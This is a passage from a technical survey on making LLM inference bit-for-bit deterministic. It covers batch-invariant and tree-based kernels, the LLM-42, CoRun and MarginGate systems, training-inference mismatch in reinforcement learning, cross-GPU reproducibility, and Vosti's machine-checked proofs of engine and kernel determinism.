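so reordering the inputs reorders the outputs and changes no bits. Batch invariance also requires a row's output to be the same for every n. A matrix multiplication kernel that uses split-K for 8 rows but not for 256 isn't batch-invariant. It can still be position-invariant, because it treats all the rows of one batch alike. If every batch had 256 rows, the kernel would never switch methods, and it could use whichever method is fastest for 256.

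Ring-based all-reduce and attention with a split cache are not position-invariant. LLM-42 and CoRun therefore use an all-reduce with a fixed order. LLM-42 also turns off cache splitting in its verification pass, and CoRun turns it off in decode.

The formula also doesn't rule out one way that requests can affect each other. Xin and colleagues mention servers that store intermediate values in 8 bits with one scale factor for the whole batch. An unusually large value in one request changes that factor, and so changes how the other requests' values are rounded. Reordering the batch doesn't change the factor, so such a kernel can satisfy the formula. The proof in *CoRun* must therefore also assume that no request's computation uses values from another request.

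### LLM-42: generate first, check afterwards

LLM-42, from January 2026, is structured like speculative decoding, except that the same model both proposes and checks the tokens. It generates tokens in ordinary, changing batches, and a verification pass periodically recomputes a window of recent tokens in a fixed shape. The user receives tokens only after this check.

Suppose the window is four tokens long and the prompt is "The sky looks". The server doesn't mix the prompt arbitrarily with other people's prompts during prefill, so the first output token, "blue", is already repeatable. Ordinary decoding then proposes "and", "clear" and "today". The verification pass takes "blue and clear today" as input and computes the next token after each of the four words in parallel.

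| Input to the verification pass | "blue" | "and" | "clear" | "today" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token from ordinary decoding | "and" | "clear" | "today" | none yet |
| Next token from verification, if all match | "and" | "clear" | "today" | "but" |
| Next token from verification, with a mismatch | "and" | "bright" | unusable | unusable |

If all three proposed tokens match, the server accepts them and also "but", which the pass computed from verified text. If the pass gives "bright" where ordinary decoding gave "clear", the server accepts "and" and "bright". It discards the rest, because the pass computed it for a text containing "clear". Decoding then resumes from "The sky looks blue and bright". Every pass yields at least one new token, so the server can't get stuck.

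A rollback shifts the window, so one run may recompute a token at the start of a window while another recomputes it at the end. Position invariance makes the two results agree. When an answer ends partway through a window, the server fills the rest with dummy tokens to keep the shape fixed.

The server must also overwrite the window's KV cache entries with those from the verification pass, as Gond and colleagues do, even when all the tokens match. Ordinary decoding stores keys and values whose last bits depend on the batch. If these stayed in the cache, later verification passes would read them and produce results that also depend on the batch. Two runs could then release different tokens even though each had passed its own checks.

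Longer windows reduce the time needed to check each token, from up to 0.75 milliseconds for short windows to 0.05 for windows of 512 tokens. But a mismatch means discarding every token after it, so the overhead of recomputing tokens rose from 6.81% with windows of 32 tokens to 46.41% with windows of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests in one pass, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

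In the test where one of 11 requests needed a deterministic answer, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 for SGLang in standard mode and 415 in deterministic mode. Gond and colleagues also ran eight offline workloads in which every request needed a deterministic answer. LLM-42 recomputed 10.97% of tokens on a set of long scientific papers and at most 2.41% on the other seven workloads.

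Those figures come from one model with 8 billion parameters. *CoRun* reports that LLM-42 rejected 17.94% of proposed tokens with Qwen3-8B, 24.25% with Qwen3-32B and 45.41% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. A small rounding difference may send a token to different experts, which would explain the higher rate for that model. The test used ShareGPT conversations. On the same dataset, Gond and colleagues had recomputed 0.32% of tokens offline but typically more than 6% online, where batch sizes vary more.

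### CoRun: give every batch the same shape

CoRun, from August 2026, fixes the shapes in advance and needs no checking. During prefill, it processes each prompt alone, so the shapes depend only on that prompt, and attention can still split the cache. During decode, it always runs a batch of 256 slots and fills the empty ones with padding. It admits a request only when the KV cache has room for the request's full permitted length, so it never has to discard part of a cache and recompute it later.

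Padding fixes the total number of tokens in a batch, but not how many tokens each expert receives in a mixture-of-experts model. Xin and colleagues describe an expert kernel whose configuration depends on the total, so padding fixes the configuration too.

The decode step for 32 requests took 32.6 milliseconds with CoRun, compared with 19.4 with standard kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. Across three large models, CoRun's throughput was 15 to 324% higher than vLLM's in batch-invariant mode. The smallest gains came on BurstGPT, a trace of real traffic with a few very long requests. In one BurstGPT run, CoRun spent the first 30 seconds processing prompts one at a time, so it generated no further tokens during that period. Standard vLLM finished the whole run in 37 seconds, and the batch-invariant mode took about 124.

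Padding wastes computation when a server has few requests. With a single active request, CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant mode once it padded to more than 64 slots. CoRun suits large offline jobs better than a service whose traffic varies.

To test determinism, the researchers ran 32 prompts on each model, both individually and in a batch of 32, generating up to eight tokens per prompt. All the tokens and their log-probabilities matched. Eight tokens is a short output, but comparing exact log-probabilities can reveal much smaller differences than comparing text.

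### MarginGate: check only the near-ties

LLM-42 rechecks every token of a deterministic request, although batching changes very few of them. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched runs of five models with a batch-invariant reference. Batching changed between 0.32% and 1.27% of tokens, counting only up to the first difference in each answer.

MarginGate treats a token as risky, and recomputes it, only when the gap between the top two logits is below a threshold. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) supports this approach, finding that token probabilities vary noticeably between runs only where several candidates have substantial probabilities.

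If rounding moves each logit by at most e, it can't reverse the order of two logits that are more than 2e apart. Chu and colleagues estimated e from sample prompts, but used the estimate only to decide which thresholds to try. They then chose the smallest threshold at which every answer to a set of mathematics problems matched the reference. The last two columns show how much time each method added to ordinary decoding with a batch size of 8.

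| Model | Estimated 2e | Threshold needed | Tokens rechecked | Added time, MarginGate | Added time, LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.03 | 1 | 4.90% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.81 | 4 | 18.56% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.42 | 8 | 29.15% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.26 | 4 | 15.05% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7.75 | 16 | 49.50% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

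MarginGate roughly halved the added time for two of the models and cut it by much more for the smallest. For the DeepSeek reasoning model, it was slower than rechecking everything. The prototype is slower than it needs to be because the serving software can't overwrite a cache entry mid-answer, which forces the prototype to restart generation after each correction. Larger batches also increase the added time. At a batch size of 64, the added time for Llama-3.1-8B was 73.6% with MarginGate and 106.5% with LLM-42.

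The thresholds are less reliable than the formula implies. For Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold of 2 is above the estimated 2e, yet 1.7% of answers still differed from the reference. Rounding must have moved some logits further than it did in the samples. In about 10% of the DeepSeek model's flips, the reference token wasn't among the batched run's top 50 candidates, which is hard to explain as a near-tie.

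*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that these disturbances come from a small set of possible arithmetic paths rather than from random noise. Calibrating at a few batch sizes can therefore miss a path that occurs only at another size, however often the tests are repeated.

Chu and colleagues' published matching rates are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests they tested about 120 answers per threshold. Even if all 120 matched, that would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5%. Their comparison at the same thresholds on three other datasets gives running times but no matching rates.

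### Three kinds of guarantee

| | CoRun | LLM-42 | MarginGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the guarantee | Construction: every step has a repeatable shape | Replay: a fixed-shape pass recomputes every decoded token | Calibration: the server rechecks tokens with small gaps |
| What would break it | A decode kernel that isn't position-invariant | The same fault in the verification pass | A flip at a gap above the threshold |
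| Are the logits repeatable? | Yes | Yes, those from the verification pass | No |

MarginGate keeps most of the cache entries from ordinary decoding and replaces an entry only when a recheck changes the token at that position. Chu and colleagues justify this with measurements showing that cached values differ slightly from the reference but don't drift further from it before the first changed token. In a separate experiment, they corrected only the positions where tokens were known to change, and an average of one to two corrections per answer made every answer match. But the small differences remain in the cache and the logits, so MarginGate can't meet the definition in *Vosti*, which requires identical logits, even if its text always matches.

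LLM-42's checks rely on the verification pass being repeatable, but they don't test this. They compare ordinary decoding with a verification pass and never compare two verification passes. The best evidence for repeatability comes from Xin and colleagues, who adapted LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and found no changed output in 87,916 comparisons. Establishing the kernels' properties before the server runs would require a proof, which is the approach in *Vosti*.

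### For some requests or for all?

In SGLang, determinism is an option for the whole server that an operator turns on at launch. It is off by default, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*. CoRun also covers all traffic. LLM-42 adds a setting to each request, also off by default, and an operator could likewise apply MarginGate to selected requests.

Gond and colleagues argue that only a small share of requests need determinism and that the rest shouldn't be slowed down by it. Their other argument, that creative uses benefit from variety, is weaker because a deterministic server can provide variety by using a new seed for each request.

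Whether a per-request option saves time depends on how many requests use it and on how much the server slows down when every request is deterministic. That slowdown has been shrinking. When all requests were deterministic, Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 only 6% slower than SGLang's deterministic mode on ShareGPT. In Xin and colleagues' later tests, LLM-42 had about half that mode's throughput, mainly because the mode had become 1.76 times as fast.

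Judging by Xin and colleagues' figures, LLM-42 raises median latency in online serving by about 20 to 26% when 2% of requests are deterministic, and by about 31 to 61% when 20% are. SGLang's deterministic mode raised it by 39 to 49% for all requests, so the two break even when around 20% of requests are deterministic. Gond and colleagues had measured an increase of only 3% when 2% of requests were deterministic, using an older version of SGLang and a different variant of the GPU.

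LLM-42's prototype pauses the whole server during each verification pass, so requests that don't ask for determinism also slow down. It also can't reuse the cached beginning of a prompt between turns of a conversation, which is a drawback for agents that resend a long history with every step. Gond and colleagues leave both problems for future work.

Xin and colleagues' own system, Detent, made every request deterministic in the same online tests and raised median latency by 3.5 to 5.1%. In offline tests, LLM-42 outperformed Detent only on long documents with at most a fifth of requests deterministic, and by no more than 2.6%. But Detent gets its speed from fixed settings tuned to the expected traffic. In one test on long documents, it took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for chat as with settings tuned for long documents. Changing the settings may also change the output bits.

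Users have to choose a per-request option in advance. If an answer turns out to have caused harm, an investigator can count on reproducing it exactly only if the user asked for determinism in the original request, and most users would have had no reason to. The provider can also see from the setting which answers somebody may later want to check.

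## Can different machines be made to give the same bits?

Batch-invariant kernels make an answer independent of the other requests on a server, but not of the type and number of its GPUs. Qi and colleagues therefore treat each GPU type and each number of GPUs as a separate deployment. Tests in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) support this choice. Repeated runs gave identical bits when the GPU model, software, number format and degree of tensor parallelism stayed the same, except with some models that store their weights as integers.

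### Changing the number of GPUs

Some ways of spreading a model over several GPUs don't affect the arithmetic. If each GPU holds a full copy of the model and serves some of the requests, adding a GPU only changes the batch sizes, and batch-invariant kernels give the same results at any batch size. If each GPU holds different layers, every sum still takes place on one GPU. Tensor parallelism can change the results because it can split a single sum across GPUs.

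*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes two ways to divide a weight matrix. In a column-parallel layer, each GPU holds some of the columns and computes some of the outputs completely, so the number of GPUs doesn't change any sum. In a row-parallel layer, each GPU holds some of the rows and computes part of every output, and an all-reduce adds the parts.

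Engineers use the two kinds of layer in pairs. The column-parallel layer comes first and leaves its outputs on the GPUs where the row-parallel layer uses them, so the GPUs have to communicate only once per pair. Attention steps and feed-forward networks typically end with a row-parallel multiplication.

The researchers gave competition mathematics problems to several models on one, two, four and eight GPUs, with batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32 and a fixed seed. With standard kernels, Qwen3-8B gave a different output in each of the 12 configurations for every problem in AIME'24. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average number of different outputs per problem to 7.87. We would expect eight if batch size no longer affected the output on one and two GPUs but still did on four and eight, where a standard all-reduce isn't batch-invariant. There would then be one output for each of the two smaller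 GPU counts and three for each of the two larger ones.

### One tree for every number of GPUs

Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, the method proposed in the same paper, fix the order of addition both within and between GPUs. Each kernel divides a long sum into tiles, adds the tiles' results in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on. The drawing shows the tree for eight tiles, and the letters show which GPU holds each tile.

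```
                              1–8
                      ┌────────┴────────┐
                     1–4               5–8
                   ┌──┴──┐           ┌──┴──┐
                  1–2   3–4         5–6   7–8
                  ┌┴┐   ┌┴┐         ┌┴┐   ┌┴┐
Tile              1 2   3 4         5 6   7 8

One GPU           A A   A A         A A   A A
Two GPUs          A A   A A         B B   B B
Four GPUs         A A   B B         C C   D D
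```

A single GPU adding eight tiles performs all seven additions. With two GPUs, GPU A adds tiles 1–4, GPU B adds tiles 5–8, and only the final addition requires communication between them. With four, each GPU adds its own two tiles, and the remaining three additions combine results from different GPUs. The sum is always computed as ((1+2)+(3+4))+((5+6)+(7+8)), with the same rounding at every step.

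The proof is by induction. If the number of GPUs is a power of two and each holds an equal run of consecutive tiles, each GPU's tiles form one complete branch of the tree. The top addition joins two halves, each with half the GPUs, and the same argument applies to each half. With three GPUs it would fail, because a third of the tiles isn't a complete branch. A sum of 6,144 products gives 24 tiles of 256, and 24 isn't a power of two, but the kernel can first add the tiles in eight groups of three and then use the tree to add the eight sums.

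With both the tree kernels and batch-invariant kernels, each prompt gave the same output in every configuration, and the top five probabilities matched exactly at every position. The researchers found this on two GPU types but tested each separately. They also had to restrict one setup, a 32-billion-parameter model on two L40S GPUs, to one request at a time, because vLLM's handling of long prompts could still change the results when memory was short.

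On four H20 GPUs, Qwen3-8B took 22 to 63% longer with batch invariance and the tree than with standard kernels. Batch invariance added 10 to 33 percentage points and the tree added another 5 to 30. Matrix multiplication with the tree ran at only 63% of cuBLAS's speed, but only the row-parallel layers need it.

### When training and inference disagree

The main application of the tree kernels is reinforcement learning. A language model writes answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make the tokens in good answers more likely. An inference engine such as vLLM usually writes the answers, a stage called rollout. A separate training engine then recomputes each token's probability to work out how to change the weights. In its simplest form, the update is

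θ ← θ + μ · R(a) · ∇ log p_train(a), with a drawn from p_rollout,

where θ stands for the weights, μ for the step size, a for the answer and R(a) for its score. The method assumes that p_train and p_rollout are the same. In practice, the engines use different kernels and often different numbers of GPUs, so they assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. This is the training-inference mismatch, which researchers measure for each token as δ = log p_train − log p_rollout.

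*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the rollout engine chose "that", but the training engine's top choice was a colon followed by a line break. The two engines' log-probabilities differed little on average, but for some tokens the difference δ was close to 1 in absolute value, so one engine's probability was about 2.7 times the other's.

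Small differences in probabilities matter because a single training step also changes them only slightly. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) found that, for tokens about which the model was equally uncertain, the median difference was 65 to 96% of the median change from one training step.

The differences also don't average out, because the rollout engine more often samples the tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the trainer does. Suppose it assigns two tokens probabilities of 52% and 48%, while the trainer assigns each 50%. Then δ is −0.039 for the first token and +0.041 for the second, but the first comes up more often, so the average is −0.0008. Over a thousand such choices, the expected total is −0.8, and the trainer would typically assign the whole answer less than half the probability that the rollout engine did.

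In the tree kernels' own training test, a small model solved 73% of the test questions after training with matching bits, 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with standard kernels. The test had only 64 questions, so the difference between 73% and 60% is about eight questions, and luck could explain much of it.

Larger experiments give stronger evidence that the mismatch does harm. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, a rollout engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. When a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was trained with standard vLLM, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067 late in training. The same model trained with VeXact reached 0.534. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a model of the same size, from 34.3% to 2.2%, which did not occur when the two engines' bits matched.

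A further test suggests how the harm arises. During the first ten steps of training a smaller model, the rollout probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to the one intended based on the scores. For these tokens, training improved the trainer's probabilities but not those of the engine that generates the answers.

Many developers correct for the mismatch instead of removing it. Truncated importance sampling weights each token by p_train/p_rollout and caps the weight so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate. The researchers who built VeXact found a combination of corrections that made training closely track training without a mismatch. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training collapsed even with truncated importance sampling. The two groups tested different models and corrections, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

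### More digits for different GPU types

Different types of GPU can give different bits even when the model runs on a single GPU. This is partly because their tensor cores, the units that multiply small blocks of matrices, round in different ways that NVIDIA doesn't document.

One response is to compute with more digits. Yuan and colleagues found that FP32 nearly eliminated the variation between configurations but takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, or about a third more than BF16. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged across the GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes they tested.

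LayerCast saves memory but not much time. As *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* points out, the GPU writes a temporary FP32 copy of each matrix and then reads that copy, so each decode step still reads the weights at full FP32 size. LayerCast also leaves the order of addition to the standard libraries. With LayerCast, none of the seven matrix multiplications tested on an A100, an L40S and an H100 gave the same bits on all three.

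ReproFuse, the system proposed in that paper, gave the same bits on all three GPUs for all seven. It avoids tensor cores and uses an ordinary multiply-add instruction, whose result the floating-point standard IEEE 754 specifies to the last bit. It chooses the tile sizes and the number of pieces in each sum from the matrix shapes alone. It converts the weights to FP32 inside the processor, so it never has to write out a full FP32 copy.

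Letting software pick the fastest settings for each GPU would undermine efforts to get the same bits from different machines. A search over the same candidate settings on three GPUs picked the same one on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the pick for one of the nine shapes, because the fastest settings were almost equally fast.

The researchers then compared whole answers from three models on four benchmarks. The last two rows of the table give the typical change in the gap between the top two logits.

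| | BF16 | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with different text on at least two GPU types | 31–100% | 0–0.51% | 0–0.08% |
| Median change in the gap, A100 and L40S | about 0.06 | 0.000018 | 0 |
| Median change in the gap, compared with the H100 | about 0.06 | 0.000036 | 0.0000079 |

ReproFuse's 0.08% is a single problem. ReproFuse covers only the multiplications by weight matrices, and on this problem the H100's attention kernel gave a slightly different result in the model's first layer. That difference grew through later layers and eventually decided a tie between two tokens, though the final answer was the same.

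### Rare or impossible?

LayerCast makes it unlikely that different machines will produce different text, but doesn't rule it out. The researchers measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions. About 1% of the gaps were below 0.1, and below that point the share of gaps smaller than x was roughly proportional to x. Making the rounding differences ten times smaller therefore makes changed tokens about ten times rarer, but only exact agreement eliminates them.

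For a rough estimate from the measurements, suppose the share of gaps smaller than x is 0.1x, which is within the measured range. A shift of size d then changes the token with probability 0.05d, because only half of shifts are in the direction that closes the gap. For BF16, that is about three tokens in a thousand, so a 1,000-token answer would almost certainly change. For LayerCast, it is about two tokens in a million. A researcher running a few hundred short problems might see no change, but a service that generates a billion tokens could expect nearly two thousand changed tokens.

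If every GPU performs the same standard operations in the same order, the results of the layers ReproFuse covers must match, even if the gaps are small. Making whole answers match would require doing the same for attention and the remaining operations.

The comparison also showed that an input can easily change unnoticed. Llama 3.2's standard prompt template includes the current date, so tests that ran past midnight sent different prompts. In some of these tests, up to 37.6% of problems appeared to diverge between GPUs, though none would have with identical prompts. The researchers held the date constant for their published results.

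ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but because it avoids tensor cores, its kernels took 2.4 times as long as tensor-core versions for a typical decoding step and 5.6 times as long for prefill. The tensor-core versions were much less accurate, however. Avoiding tensor cores also removes the H100's main advantage. In one test, the cheaper L40S was faster than the H100 on four of the five kinds of matrix multiplication in a model.

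### Fixing every operation in software

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) introduces RepOps, a library that lets a client compare results from computing providers with different hardware. For matrix multiplication, RepOps computes many outputs in parallel but adds the products for each output one after another. There are no partial sums to combine, so the result doesn't depend on the number of processors. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential, and it includes every operation that Llama models need.

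Arun and colleagues say in their introduction that the extra time is under 30% for matrices with dimensions above 1,024, but their benchmarks show about 35% on a T4 GPU and 60 to 70% on an RTX 3090. Whole-model inference took 58% longer for a Llama model with one billion parameters on an A100, and 98% longer for one with eight billion on an A100 with more memory. These comparisons are with ordinary FP32, so a provider that uses BF16 would probably see a larger slowdown.

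RepOps supports only FP32 on a single GPU, and the tests of ReproFuse also used one GPU at a time. Neither shows that a model split across four GPUs of one type would produce the same bits as the same model split across two GPUs of another type.

### Reproducing one GPU's rounding on another machine

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rounding of the original GPU's kernels on a CPU, without changing the kernels. An auditor could then check a matrix multiplication without owning the same GPU, and the provider would not have to slow down its service.

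To do this, Badash and colleagues had to find out how tensor cores add. In their tests, one operation adds 16 products to a running total. They chose large numbers that cancelled each other out and placed tiny numbers among them. A tiny number disappears if the hardware adds it together with the large numbers, but survives if the large numbers have already cancelled. They tried every group of products to work out which ones the hardware adds together.

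To add 16 products to a running total, Ampere GPUs, such as the A100, add the first eight in one step and the other eight in a second. Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, add all 16 in one step. Both cut off digits that don't fit instead of rounding to the nearest value.

Suppose the first two products are 2²⁰ and −2²⁰, the ninth is 2⁻²⁰, and the rest are zero. On an A100, the large numbers cancel in the first step, so the result should be 2⁻²⁰, which is correct. On an H100, 2⁻²⁰ is too small to register next to the large numbers, so the result should be 0.

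Badash and colleagues also give an example with four products whose exact sum is about 0.002. An A100 returns 0.0020 and an L40S returns 0. The software may have used different kernels on the two GPUs. The order of addition inside the tensor cores doesn't explain the difference, because Badash and colleagues found the same structure in both GPUs when they tested them.

The simulators matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 matrices. Simulating the multiplication of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. Running 4,096 tokens through a model with eight billion parameters involves about 480 times as many multiplications, even without attention, so it would take more than five hours at that speed. That may be acceptable for an occasional check, but not for checking a large share of a provider's traffic.

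Badash and colleagues leave whole models and attention to future work. Reproducing a full forward pass would also require knowing how each kernel divides its sums, since the same GPU can run many kernels.

### Making the order irrelevant

An older approach produces the same sum regardless of the order of addition, so machines don't have to agree on an order. Demmel and Nguyen developed it in *Fast Reproducible Floating-Point Summation* (2013) for scientific computing, where parallel programs had the same problem with rounding.

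One method cuts every number into slices at fixed digit positions and adds each slice separately. For example, 41.37, 2.85 and 0.694 can be cut into one slice for the whole numbers and another for the first two decimals. The first slice gives 41 + 2 + 0 = 43. The second gives 37 + 85 + 69 = 191 hundredths, or 1.91. The total is 44.91, and the remaining 0.004 is always lost. As *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) explains, the sum of each slice is exact, so the order of addition can't affect it. More slices make the result more accurate.

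Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen, in *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation*, describe a data structure for reproducible sums called a binned number. NVIDIA's library for summing lists now offers a similar method as a stricter setting, which gives the same bits on all supported GPUs but takes 20 to 30% longer for long lists on an H200. The default setting, a fixed tree, can give different bits on different GPU types because the tile sizes may differ.

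This doesn't directly solve the problem for language models, because most of their additions happen inside tensor cores, where software can't control the rounding. Zhu and colleagues' system, UniMatch, applies a related idea only where GPUs or thread blocks combine partial results. Where it can, it divides a layer so that each GPU computes complete outputs and no partial results need to be added. Elsewhere, it converts the partial results to integers before adding them, because integer addition gives the same total in any order.

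With UniMatch, rollout and training gave identical bits even though they divided the model among GPUs differently. A training step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with the unmodified engines. Zhu and colleagues found that the alternative, forcing both engines to use the same order, could reduce training throughput by up to 91%. This slowdown is much larger than the one reported for the tree kernels, but part of it comes from turning off other kinds of parallelism, and the model was larger.

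The training and rollout engines can't always add numbers in the same order. To train on a long answer, engineers may divide it among GPUs according to its final length, which the rollout engine can't know while generating the answer. Integer addition gives the same sum in any order, but it can't correct differences already present in the partial results. Both engines must therefore use the same implementation of each basic operation, and tensor cores that round differently would still give different bits.

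## Can determinism be proved instead of tested?

Tests can show that a server isn't deterministic, but not that it is. *Vosti* (September 2026) reports tests of the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, then introduces an inference engine, also called Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that it meets the paper's definition of determinism.

### Four ways to vary a run

The tests changed one aspect of the execution at a time and compared the logits for the whole vocabulary bit for bit. The prompts were random tokens, with lengths near the points where a server changes its batching, chunking or attention.

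- **Batch:** 32 prompts ran alone, then in batches of 2, 4 and 8 in various orders.
- **Chunking:** 18 prompts went through prefill in one piece, then with chunk limits from 64 to 1,024 tokens.
- **Prefill and decode:** one server generated 128 tokens after each of three prompts. A second server computed the logits for the same positions in prefill, from the prompt and the answer so far.
- **Prefix reuse:** a prompt ran on an empty cache, then on a cache that another request had filled with the same beginning.

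The table counts the comparisons in which every bit matched. FA3 (FlashAttention 3) and Triton are two sets of attention kernels.

| Model | Deterministic mode | Batch (of 296) | Chunking (of 90) | Prefill and decode (of 384) | Prefix reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | vLLM, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | vLLM, Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| Llama3.1-8B | SGLang, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
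| Llama3.1-8B | SGLang, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| Gemma3-4B | SGLang, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma3-4B | SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

Three of the four configurations passed everything on the Llama model, but all four failed in every category on the Gemma model. They still usually performed better than the default modes. In the batch test on Gemma3-4B, for example, vLLM's default mode matched only 70 times.

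The three matches for SGLang's Triton kernels probably come from the first token after each prompt. Both servers compute that token in prefill, so three of the 384 comparisons don't involve decode. We would expect this result if every position that one server computed in decode came out differently.

Some of the causes came up earlier: FA3's length limit for the whole batch, SGLang's different methods for prefill and decode, and vLLM's handling of hidden tiles. The researchers also found that SGLang's decode step can pass FA3 a wider table of cache locations than prefill does. The table's width affects the choice of kernel variant even when the valid keys are the same.

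These explanations cover only some of the mismatches. On Gemma3-4B, vLLM failed all 90 chunking comparisons with both sets of kernels. The shortest prompt had 63 tokens and would fit in one chunk at every limit, so splitting the prompt is unlikely to be the only cause.

*Vosti* cautions that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug, and the two projects do promise different things. In the documentation, vLLM's developers promise results that don't depend on batch size or request order. Their list of validated models includes Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. For one model with windowed attention, they note that they left out the comparison of decode with prefill.

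SGLang's documentation describes "fully deterministic inference" that works with chunked prefill and, for the Triton kernels, with prefix caching. The check it recommends counts distinct outputs and passes if there is only one. A server can pass even if prefill and decode produce different results, as long as it always computes a given position in the same phase. The difference matters when the server rebuilds discarded cache entries in prefill.

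### The engine proof

A server with batch-invariant kernels can still return different answers if its engine passes the kernels the wrong cached values. Vosti's proof therefore has one part for the engine, which schedules requests and manages the cache, and another for the kernels.

The engine is a Rust program that the researchers verified with a tool called Verus. A programmer specifies what each function requires and ensures, and Verus tries to prove, usually with the theorem prover Z3, that the code meets this specification for all inputs. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that adds two numbers. It requires the first to be at most 1,000 and the second at most 900, and ensures that the result is at most 1,900.

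The engine proof contains no floating-point arithmetic. It represents each GPU operation by a mathematical function about which it assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. From these functions it builds two reference values for a configuration W and a token history h:

- Forward(W, h) is the logits that the model computes from h with an empty cache.
- KV(W, h, p) is the keys and values at position p in that computation. They depend only on the tokens up to p.

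The central invariant is that every value in the cache equals the value that recomputation would give. For every stored prefix q and every position p in it,

cache[slot(q, p)] = KV(W, q, p), bit for bit.

The main theorem covers one engine step. If this invariant and some bookkeeping conditions hold before the step, they also hold after it, and the logits for every request that produces an output in that step equal Forward(W, h).

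Suppose each page of the cache holds two tokens. Two finished requests, "The sky looks blue" and "The sky was grey", have left three pages behind:

| Page | Tokens | Parent page |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | "The sky" | none |
| 2 | "looks blue" | 7 |
| 9 | "was grey" | 7 |

When a new request, "The sky looks clear", is admitted, it has no cached values yet, so there is nothing new for the invariant to cover.

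**Cache hit.** The engine computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and uses it to find a candidate, page 7. Different texts can have the same hash, so the engine also compares the tokens themselves, the page's parent and its depth in the text. By the invariant, page 7 holds the correct values for "The sky". Later words can't affect those values, so they are also correct for "The sky looks clear".

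In the forward step, the model processes "looks clear" with page 7 as context. The kernels receive the same inputs as they would in a computation from scratch, so they produce the same new keys, values and logits. The engine writes the new values to a page that no other request is using. It also looks up all cache hits before it registers any pages from the current step, so no request can read an unfinished page.

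When memory runs short, the engine may evict page 2 or page 9, but it must keep page 7 while it is the parent of another page. Otherwise the engine could refill page 7 with "My car", and page 9 would appear to continue that text. A request beginning "My car was grey" would then match page 9, whose values came from "The sky was grey".

Two requests with the same prompt and sampler state therefore get the same logits for their first output. The token-by-token argument that Qi and colleagues and *CoRun* also use then extends the agreement to every later output, as the definition requires. Verus also checks this induction. The scheduler can still batch, delay and place requests freely.

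### The kernel proof

Vosti's kernels are written in Triton, a language for describing operations on whole tiles of numbers. For each kernel, the researchers wrote a contract that relates two calls, and a separate verifier checks the source code against it.

For matrix multiplication, let a be the matrix of activations with one row per token, b the K × N weight matrix and c the output. Call L has any number of rows and call R has only one. The contract states that, for every row x of L,

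if a_L[x] = a_R[0] and b_L = b_R, then c_L[x] = c_R[0],

where all equalities are bit for bit. It makes no assumption about the other rows of a_L, so the other requests in the batch can contain anything.

The kernel runs one program for each tile of the output, which adds the K products slice by slice to an accumulator that starts at zero. Suppose a tile has 16 rows, a slice covers 64 products, K is 4,096 and x is 37, counting rows from zero. The verifier's argument then goes as follows:

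1. Row 37 lies in the third row of tiles, which covers rows 32 to 47, and it is row 5 within its tile. The verifier pairs the programs for those tiles with the programs for the single row in R.
2. K and the slice length are the same in both calls, so each program goes through 64 slices. The verifier pairs the slices in order.
3. Working backwards from the output row, the verifier finds what each addition needs: the same row of the previous accumulator, one slice of that token's activations and the matching weights. The contract's assumptions cover all of these.
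4. Both accumulators start at zero. If they agree before a slice, the same operation on equal inputs makes them agree after it, so they agree at the end.

Z3 checks the conditions about indices, such as whether the loops have the same length and whether the assumed equalities cover every input the row needs. If a kernel used the batch size to decide how to split its sums, the two loops could differ in length, and the pairing in step 2 would then fail.

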